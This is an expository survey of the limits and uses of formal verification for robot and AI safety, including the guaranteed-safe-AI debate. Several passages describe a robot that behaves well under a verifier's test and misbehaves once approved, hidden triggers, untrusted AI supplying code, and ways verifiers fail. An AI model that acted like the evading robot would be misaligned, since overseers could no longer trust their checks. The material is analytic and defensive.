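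The first result is that no algorithm can determine, for every robot with unlimited memory, whether it will always obey the rule. Such a robot could obey the rule while also running a hundred steps of an unrelated calculation in every cycle, and switch to a program that breaks the rule if the calculation ever stops. Each cycle would still finish on time. Determining whether the robot will always obey therefore requires determining whether the calculation will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in general. The robot needs unlimited memory because the calculation may need more and more space. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption for real robots.

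Their main result requires only limited memory. In it, one robot sends an instruction to another, which must choose between, say, turning left and turning right. The observer considers it ethical to tell the second robot to go left but not right, and has a module that predicts whether an instruction will be ethical.

Suppose a robot of type A is programmed to query the module whenever it meets another robot. If the other robot is of type B, A checks whether the instruction that one B would send to another B in this situation is ethical. It sends "go right" if the answer is yes and "go left" if the answer is no. When it meets another A, the query is about its own behaviour, and it then does the opposite of what the module predicted.

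The argument doesn't depend on how the module works, so it rules out every deterministic module, even one that isn't a computer program. But it does need several assumptions:

- A robot can read the program and current state of the robot it is addressing.
- In the situations concerned, the instruction depends only on the situation and on the other robot's program and state.
- The robot can consult the module, and the module answers within the time and memory available to a robot.
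- The module always answers yes or no, and never "I don't know".
- Manufacturers may build robots with any program the language allows, including this one.

The theorem can hold even for robots with limited memory because of the third assumption. A manufacturer could in principle check such a robot by going through all its possible states on a much larger computer that the robot cannot reach. The robot would then have no prediction to contradict.

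In a later paper, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove a close counterpart of Rice's theorem for robots that can run any computation or pass it to an outside computer. They also consider a verifier that reads the program, tests the robot for a limited time and gives a verdict. A robot can defeat this verifier by behaving well during the test and misbehaving once it has been approved. The robot doesn't need unlimited computing power to do this, but it has to find out the verdict. The paper notes that the general problem is decidable when finite-state machines can describe both the robot's behaviour and the property.

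### A railway switch and a superintelligence

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) base a moral dilemma on the halting problem in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden trigger, such as a certain date, that sends a trolley towards people working on the track. A robot guard should release her if the software is harmless and detain her if it isn't. She gives the guard the complete source code, which determines the right answer, but no program for the guard can answer correctly for every piece of software she might deliver.

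This remains true even if she promises that her software always finishes quickly. Suppose that, for an input of n characters, the software runs some calculation for n steps and diverts the trolley only if the calculation has stopped by then. The software always finishes promptly, but whether any input triggers the diversion depends on whether the calculation ever stops. A guard that tried every input would eventually find a trigger if there was one, but would never finish checking if there was none.

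An easier option for the railway is to reject any switch software that arrives without a proof. Englert and colleagues themselves note that some programs are easy to analyse. For example, one can often tell that a program will stop because none of its loops can run forever.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the theory to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume that the AI includes every program a general-purpose computer can run, and argue that containing it would require simulating it, which is infeasible. Their argument includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether running a program will harm humans. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that this proof applies only to arbitrary programs. A robot that runs whatever code people send it comes close to meeting their assumption, but a verified shield can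 still stop its arm in time.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that no machine can determine with certainty whether an artificial moral agent will always reach a decision. Engineers can set a time limit after which an undecided robot brakes. This would not count as acting morally under the paper's definition, which requires a moral agent to make a new decision in every situation, but the robot only has to stop to avoid hitting a person in its path.

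### Robots that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June 2026, extends these results to systems that change their own programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For rules that meet certain conditions, the preprint proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving that status.

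Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe even if the current one is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, as an example in the preprint shows. In the example, a program has the desired property if it gives an output for every input, and the modified program gives no output for any input except zero. Anyone who knows that the current program has the property therefore knows that the next one will lack it. The question no algorithm can decide in this example is whether the current program has the property.

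The stronger conclusion is true of some rules for self-modification, such as one that makes a robot's next version misbehave if a calculation specified by the current version ever stops. But designers don't have to use such rules.

None of this applies to a robot with a fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take far too long in practice. A robot with one megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million possible states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Proofs can avoid the search by using the program's structure, as the collision proof for the cart does.

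Many real robots receive updates or continue to learn, so their programs change. The preprint discusses two remedies. The designer can restrict the robot to a small set of permitted changes, or the robot can stop after each change until someone has verified the new version. Gumbau Mezquita presents these as sacrifices, because the robot loses some useful improvements or has to wait. They seem small for a hospital robot, which does not need to rewrite its braking software during a shift.

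### Designing a robot so that someone can verify it

Steve Omohundro answered the halting-problem objection in an online discussion by pointing out that nobody needs to be able to verify every possible program, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

This is a good answer to the theorems because of what they deny. They deny that there is a checker C such that

for every program p: C(p) correctly reports whether p is safe

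A manufacturer needs only one useful program and a proof that it is safe, which may be possible even though no procedure can check every program. Similarly, no general method can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but x + 2 = 5 obviously has one.

An inspector who reviews robots from many manufacturers doesn't need a universal checker either. Each manufacturer can submit a proof with its robot, and the inspector can run a proof checker on it. If a proof is missing or wrong, the inspector answers "not proved", which does not mean "unsafe". The robot that does the opposite would get this answer and stand still, and the inspector would have made no false claim.

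An inspector who requires a proof of safety will turn away some robots that are in fact safe. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of rules that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and these can include statements that a certain program is safe. A manufacturer whose robot is turned away for this reason can write a simpler program and try again.

The impossibility papers do not rule out this approach. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that designers may use, and their later paper calls for systems that are correct by construction. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, uses Rice's theorem to show that no automatic procedure can check every agent against a set of rules, but says that people may still prove that a particular agent obeys them. He warns that they would have to repeat the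 proof after every change to the agent's code. He therefore considers a separate component, much like the shield for robot arms, that can stay the same while the rest of the agent learns.

Omohundro's answer is less helpful for an existing robot whose designers never planned to verify it. If a large neural network controls the robot, the designers may have to add a shield or restrict what the robot can do.

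### A correct answer about the wrong property

Another of Jilk's arguments applies however well the program is designed. A rule about a robot's actions is useful only if it leads to good outcomes in the world. He argues that deriving such a rule would require a complete model of the world, including human psychology. He concludes that attempts to validate physical outcomes are futile.

That claim is too strong for a robot with a narrow task. The proof for the machine guard establishes a physical outcome, that the blade is stationary, using a few limits on hands and brakes rather than a complete model of either. Jilk is mainly concerned with general intelligence that can act anywhere, and he accepts that more limited methods may be useful in narrow, regulated settings.

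His example of the rule "never kill a human" is more convincing. Suppose the robot can recognise humans perfectly, and its designers define killing with a list of methods, weapons and poisons. The list will never be complete, and a robot that gains something from a person's death will find a method that isn't on it. If the designers instead forbid the robot to "cause" a death, they have the same difficulty defining "cause".

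He also describes a robot with an inner module that reports whether it will choose a good action or a bad one. The developers make the module always report "good", which is easy to prove. The proof is worthless because the rest of the robot determines what happens.

A specification can allow harm even if the robot is simple enough to check completely. Suppose a robot hands out tablets on a hospital ward, and its controller has twenty yes-or-no variables, which give it about a million states. A model checker goes through all of them and confirms that the robot never gives a patient more tablets than the prescription lists. Then the pharmacy switches to tablets of twice the strength, and the patients receive double doses. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would verify this controller, because the controller meets its specification.

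## How much confidence a proof gives when its assumptions may be false

When the pharmacy changed its tablets, one of the assumptions in the robot's proof became false, though the proof itself remained valid. How much confidence a proof gives in practice depends on how often its assumptions fail. There is little evidence about this from robots, since few verified ones have worked among people for long. But programmers have been verifying compilers, network software and cryptography for years, and other researchers have searched the verified software for faults.

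### Faults in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if some of them crash. All three prototypes had machine-checked proofs, but the paper reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

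Verdi's server, for example, relied on the operating system to deliver each request in one piece. When only part of a request arrived, the server tried to decode the fragment and crashed. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. IronFleet did discard duplicates, but when the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this requirement. A robot that hands out tablets on request could give a patient a second dose if it treated a repeated message as a new request.

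The most alarming bug was in a tool that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the software that searches for proofs crashed, the tool failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for a program containing a false assertion. The software did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the part that the proofs covered, the protocols that keep the computers consistent. They found none in any of the three prototypes. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, the result is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

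A compiler translates a robot's source code into instructions for its processor, so a faulty compiler can also make the robot misbehave even if the source code is correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

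One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Six of its bugs were in the unverified front end. One of these made the translated program treat −1 as greater than 1. In a robot, such a mistake could turn a slightly negative distance into an enormous positive one. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number.

The middle part of a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. The researchers found 49 bugs in this part of GCC and 75 in the same part of LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in CompCert's. After CompCert's main developer extended its verified portion, the researchers could no longer find any mistranslation in the development version, despite using about six years of processor time to look.

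More recent tests have found faults in similar places. A post on kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in the theorem prover Lean. In 105 million runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors of the kinds tested, according to jmason.ie (2026), a blog that quotes the results. But the module that opens archive files had no theorems, and it reserved as much memory as a file's header stated, so a malicious file could crash the program. Another bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assume to be correct.

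A dispute between two companies about cryptographic software is harder to judge, since both have an interest in the outcome. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed in two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software (2026), where Kobeissi works, quotes Cryspen's reply that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, then claims to have found three, two in a specification and one in a proof. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) acknowledges that an older verified library has had several bugs in nine years. Two were in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that accompany its 135,000 generated lines.

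Bugs in the theorem prover itself seem to be the smallest of these concerns. According to the newsletter Computer Things, they are much rarer than any other cause of failure in verified code. Developers can therefore concentrate their tests on the boundary of the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this boundary that detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### A Wi-Fi proof that is still true

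In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi connections. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) notes that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and that the encryption is secure. Apart from guessing passwords, nobody had found an attack in over a decade.

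*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains how the attack works. The encryption uses a counter that must never repeat a value with the same key. When the laptop receives the third message, it installs the key, sets the counter to zero and sends the fourth message as confirmation. The attacker blocks this confirmation, so the router sends the third message again. The laptop then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. As a result, it repeats old counter values, which lets the attacker decrypt messages.

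The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about its secrecy is still true. The earlier proofs did not model how keys are installed, so they missed the problem, which Vanhoef noticed while rereading some code. The first repairs had not been proved to work, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around them. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to include the attack, and proved that certain later countermeasures prevent it.

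An attacker can also exploit the rounding errors that many neural network verifiers ignore. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took images that a network classified correctly and darkened them until a verifier could only just certify that small changes would not affect the label. They then used the verifier to find a permitted change that almost altered the label. Finally, they adjusted the pixels by less than a millionth at a time until the accumulated rounding errors changed the network's answer, even though the verifier had certified that no permitted change could do so.

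A robot would rarely come across such an image by chance, since the image has to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. So rounding is probably more of a security problem than a cause of ordinary accidents. Jia and Rinard recommend verifiers that allow for rounding, or networks designed to avoid these errors.

### From a proof to a probability

A hospital considering a verified robot needs to know how much risk remains. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) studies a similar question about feared catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator threatening humanity. Scientists had calculated tiny probabilities for such events, but each figure is the probability of the event assuming that the argument behind the calculation is sound.

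For a robot, let A be the statement that all the assumptions of its safety proof hold throughout its working life. A has to include the assumption that the formal requirement rules out everything people would count as harm. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

where P(harm | A) is the probability of harm if A is true. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people can disagree only about the numbers that go into it.

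If a proof is valid, the probability of harm is zero when its assumptions are true, so the only remaining risk comes from false assumptions. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some assumption is false, and that a false assumption leads to harm one time in ten. The risk of harm is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

A more elaborate proof of the same theorem would not reduce this figure. Making the assumptions more likely to hold would help, as would limiting the damage if they don't. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of each.

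| | Chance that an assumption is false | Chance of harm if one is | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| With frequent brake tests and a higher assumed speed for people | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 |
| With a runtime monitor that prevents nine in ten of the injuries | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| With both | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500,000 |

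A hospital might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk that a robot will injure someone during its lifetime. But a manufacturer that sells 50,000 of these robots should expect about five of them to injure someone. If the assumptions fail separately for each robot, as when brakes wear out, the chance of at least one injury is more than 99%. If they fail for all the robots at once, as when the assumed top speed for people is too low, the same average of five could come from a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 5,000 injuries and otherwise none.

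The hardest part is finding realistic numbers. Ord and colleagues look for clues in how often experts make mistakes. Under one statistical model, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right.

Ord and colleagues also attribute an argument's failure to an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a wrong calculation. A proof checker nearly eliminates wrong calculations. For a braking robot, the theory is Newtonian mechanics, which nobody has reason to doubt at the robot's speed. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the model, which might include the assumption that the floor is dry.

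If a designer can estimate the chance that each assumption is false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of those chances. For twenty assumptions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, that total is 1 in 500, and the limit holds even if some of them tend to fail together. But the sum leaves out any assumption that nobody wrote down.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could also mean the true risk is lower than calculated, but a calculated risk of zero or close to it leaves hardly any room for that. Some doubt always remains because any argument might contain a mistake, but they argue that a second, independent argument can reduce it considerably. For instance, a robot could have both a proof that it brakes in time and a soft cover that makes collisions harmless. A second proof that assumes the same top speed for people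 would add much less.

A proof could also state a bound on the risk itself, as some proposals for guaranteed safe AI suggest, but this bound would still depend on the proof's assumptions. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

Testing seems able to measure the remaining risk directly. Suppose a robot fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn = 3. So after n hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n failures per hour.

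The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is less than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two researchers at NASA, concluded in 1993 that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software by testing is infeasible.

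More modest targets can be tested. Running thirty robots around the clock for six weeks without a failure could show that the rate is below one failure in 10,000 hours. But by the same formula, a fleet with no accidents this year could, at the 95% bound, have three next year.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes. If the developers update the software or fix a fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again. The same applies if the robots move to a hospital with steeper ramps. A simulator can produce a billion hours much faster, but it can't reveal a false assumption that it shares with the proof.

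Testing gives more confidence when it is combined with a proof. Suppose the robot will never harm anyone if all the proof's assumptions hold, and a developer is 99.9% sure that they do. If an assumption is false, the robot fails at some unknown rate. A high rate would probably cause a failure during n hours of testing, and a low rate would probably cause none in the next n hours. The worst case is a rate in between, which gives the robot a 50% chance of getting through n hours without a failure. The chance that the robot passes the test and then fails in the next n hours is then 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000.

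However long the robot runs after passing the test, the risk never exceeds the 1 in 1,000 chance that an assumption is false. Without the proof, n successful hours would be compatible with 3,000 failures over a period a thousand times as long. The proof is a large improvement, but the size of the remaining risk depends on the developer's judgement that the assumptions are 99.9% likely to be true.

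### A backup that may be perfect

In a 2012 paper, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby applied this kind of judgement to systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. One channel is complicated and probably contains faults, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. The other is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning it might never fail however long it runs.

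If engineers know only how often each channel fails, they can't safely multiply the two rates to estimate how often both fail together, because both may fail in the same difficult situations. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found many shared errors in separately written programs. Yang and colleagues mention this experiment, but saw no sign of shared errors among unrelated compilers.

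Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the failure rate of the complicated channel, p, by the probability that the simple channel is not perfect, q. An accident requires the complicated channel to fail and the simple one to be imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on the situation. Once p is known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change the probability that the complicated one will fail this time.

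The idea suits a learned controller behind a verified shield. If the controller proposes a dangerous movement in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a person, and the shield has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the risk per encounter is at most 1 in a million. If the controller were retrained every month, no feasible amount of testing could establish the same figure for the controller alone.

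A shield verified to meet its specification is still imperfect if its camera can't see black coats. If the controller uses the same camera, the flaw makes the controller less reliable too, so p is higher in the cases where the shield is imperfect. If the controller fails in one encounter in ten in those cases, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. A separate sensor for the shield would help prevent this. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such links through the assessor's uncertainty about p and q. They treat separately the harm a backup can do by stepping in when it shouldn't, as when a van brakes hard for a plastic bag.

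### Assurance cases

In industries such as nuclear power and the railways, engineers often set out the grounds for such judgements in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts from a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. Many engineers also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Part of an assurance case for the hospital cart could look like this:

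| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid. | A proof checker accepted it. | The software that runs the checker overlooks an error message. |
| The robot's program does what the verified model allows. | Developers used a verified compiler and tested the code at the boundary of the proof. | An update changes the program. |
| The brakes slow the cart at 2 m/s² or more. | A technician measures them every month. | Someone has just mopped the floor. |
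| Nobody near the cart moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. | Researchers recorded people's movements on the ward. | A nurse runs to an emergency. |
| The software detects everyone within 1.45 metres. | Its estimates matched the true positions in recorded scenes. | The recordings include too few people in wheelchairs. |

The first claim is about the proof, and the others are about whether the proof applies to the real robot. Different people have to supply the evidence for those other claims, and a reviewer can challenge each of them without reading the mathematics. In this example, the objection about the nurse is strong enough that the designers should assume a higher speed or keep the cart away from emergency routes.

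An assurance case can fail badly if its writers look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a type of assurance case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They missed the fire hazard that preparing the case should have uncovered.

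### Hazards that nobody has listed

Reviewers can look for missing defeaters, but they can't know that they have found them all. The standard ISO 21448 (2022) addresses this problem for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera that works as designed can't see a cyclist against a low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to be driving itself.

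ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They search for unknown ones with methods such as long test drives and randomly varied simulations, and keep watching for them after the car goes on sale. Like ISO's robot standards, ISO 21448 requires only that the risk be acceptably low.

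Engineers can estimate how often a robot will meet new kinds of situation, even though they can't name the unknown hazards in advance. A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a robot has recorded 10,000 encounters, and 40 kinds of encounter occurred only once, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about 0.4%. The estimate depends on how people sort encounters into kinds, and it doesn't show how many of the new kinds would be dangerous.

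The number of hazards matters as well as how often they occur. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in 2018 that testing self-driving cars and fixing each problem as it appears may not make them safe enough. Suppose a robot injures someone once in 10,000 hours. If a single hazard causes all the injuries, a test of 100,000 hours will reveal it about ten times, and fixing it removes the whole risk. But if there are 100,000 hazards, each of which causes an injury once in a billion hours, the same test reveals about ten of them, and fixing those lowers the risk by only 0.01%. The designers would then do better to make the robot slower or lighter, which reduces the harm from many hazards without having to identify them.

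## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI in the physical world, and the dispute over them

Making a robot slower and lighter reduces accidents, but it protects people less against an opponent looking for ways to misuse the robot. Some AI researchers expect future AI systems to be such opponents and think only mathematical proof can keep people safe from them. Their proposals cover robots and drones as well as computers. Critics reply that nobody can prove such safety in the physical world.

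### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim in *Provably safe systems*, that their approach is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at almost any task. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do anything provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a way for a robot to run control programs written by a powerful AI that nobody trusts. The AI must supply a proof that its program meets the robot's specification. A secure chip in the robot checks the proof and lets power reach the motors only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro call the chip a "provable contract" and a program that comes with its own proof "proof-carrying code", an idea that the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. The AI may not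 write the checker, which can be very small. One checker that covers ordinary mathematics has only 300 lines of code.

They would put similar locks on drones, laboratory machines that make DNA, and the chips that run AI. They expect neural networks to remain too messy to verify, so other AI tools would have to work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. A device built this way would obey its contract because violating the contract would be "provably physically impossible".

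Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof, using Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem). The theorem is that any statement true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

But the theorem only shows that the property fails in some structure that fits the axioms, which may not be the real world. If the axioms for the hospital door set no limit on its weight, nobody can prove that it stops within 20 cm, because the axioms also allow a door that weighs a tonne. The actual door weighs 25 kg, and the lack of a proof does not make it more dangerous. The inference from unprovable to unsafe is sounder for a computer, whose possible states an engineer can describe exactly, than for a corridor with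 people in it.

An adversary can also make one of a proof's assumptions false. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, although no instruction changed them. A proof about a program's instructions assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there, so its guarantee can fail even though the proof is still valid. Omohundro himself cites this attack as a reason to model the physics of the chip as well.

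Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper is therefore partly a list of challenge problems for others to solve. These include building provably valid sensors and finding a method to bound the errors that arise when engineers describe a lock or a motor as if it were a computation. A robot's guarantee would depend on solving both.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) followed with a more cautious version. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Joseph Halpern, who helped develop the causal definition of harm. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time.

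For each component, they rank the ways of building it by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels per component.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
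| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of people judges the system | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 10: a guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, developers know how much of the system a finite search left unchecked, and at level 9 they have an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

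The highest level for world models requires a guarantee to hold in every possible world, which rules out most of what people want from a robot. A controller can be guaranteed never to command a speed above 1 metre per second, because that concerns only its own output, but there is no such guarantee that nobody gets hurt, because in some possible worlds the floor collapses. The next level down requires a model formally derived from the laws of physics. The shield for robot arms is closer to level 3. Experts can audit its assumption that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, but nobody has derived that figure from physics.

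Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, including a household robot for people who need help at home. Its specification includes tidying rooms, bringing objects and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model has to cover different homes and the robot's limits. They leave out the hard part, which is defining harm for this robot and saying what it may assume about the people around it. Their sketch of a self-driving car is more detailed. The car has a ranked set of rules for normal driving, a smaller set for a backup system, and monitors that switch to the backup system when an assumption about the surroundings fails.

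They deal with uncertainty about the world model in several ways. Where people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can allow a whole set of behaviours, as the proofs for the cart do. A system can also use many models at once, weighted by how plausible they are. And if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a robot with a proof of safety for n steps stays safe with a probability of at least

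(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second, and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each. The guaranteed probability that it harms no one is then about 96% for an hour and 75% for an eight-hour shift. The actual probability would be higher, since most errors in the model injure nobody, but the guarantee can't be based on that.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't reduce the total risk from errors in the model unless someone also checks the model against new observations.

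### A Mars lander, bridges and a container ship

In a 2024 post, Dickson objects to both proposals, first on the grounds that proofs are about systems of symbols. His example is the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would cut failures from about 50 in 100 missions to about 40.

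He concludes that the most we can get is guarantees about rough approximations of a machine's behaviour, over short periods.

Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges, some of which have stood for centuries, because engineers have precise design rules and know when the rules apply. He argued that an AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the rules, and that anyone could check the proof without having to trust the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that imperfect models can make things much safer, but even a collapse rate below 0.4% is not a guarantee.

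Another commenter objected that bridge-design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. The commenter argued that someone who wanted it to fall could probably design a bridge that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not stop such an adversary, and said this is why a proof has to cover everything an adversary could do.

He then brought up the 2024 collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which killed six people after a container ship lost power and hit a pier. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is hopelessly difficult at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. No level in between is obviously the right one.

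Omohundro answered that physical failures are in general impossible to prevent, but that engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage. This aim is reasonable but much weaker than making violations physically impossible.

The limit to "short periods" that Dickson raises is less of a problem than he suggests. In a later reply to various critics, a researcher who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* described a design in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup could still take over safely, so the verifier has to check just a couple of steps ahead each time. The shield for robot arms works the same way, and its guarantee has no time limit.

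### Threats that are hard to model or measure

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

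One commenter complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than anyone had made. Dalrymple and colleagues write of DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower property. Omohundro described an even simpler version, in which the machine makes a sequence only if a regulator has signed it cryptographically. The proof would then cover the signature check, and the regulator would judge the biology.

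The complaint is only partly fair. Tegmark and Omohundro did write that AI for biochemical design would produce nothing unless it was "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a system that estimates whether a sequence is dangerous. The regulator's signature is a measurable stand-in for safety, but the regulator may sign something harmful. A robot that runs only signed programs has the same problem.

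The co-author who answered the critics proposed a way to prove that a virus can't infect people. It might be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would be a sound over-approximation if biologists know all the ways into a cell, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

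A different commenter pointed out that guaranteed safe AI may use probabilities, whereas Dickson attacks a promise of zero failures. Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability, and that even a 1% chance of failure is too high against a terrorist with a DNA machine. This reply is weaker for a hospital robot, because usually nobody is searching for its weak points and a well-supported limit of one injury in a million hours would be worth having.

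Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, which requires accurate models of the world, so such models must be possible. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every route to harm, which is more than an AI needs to plan one route that works. A clumsy robot can also injure someone without planning anything.

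Their other, more convincing answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs.

In the third objection, Dickson argues that even with perfect models, nobody could measure the state of the world in enough detail to use them. By 2024, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes of data.

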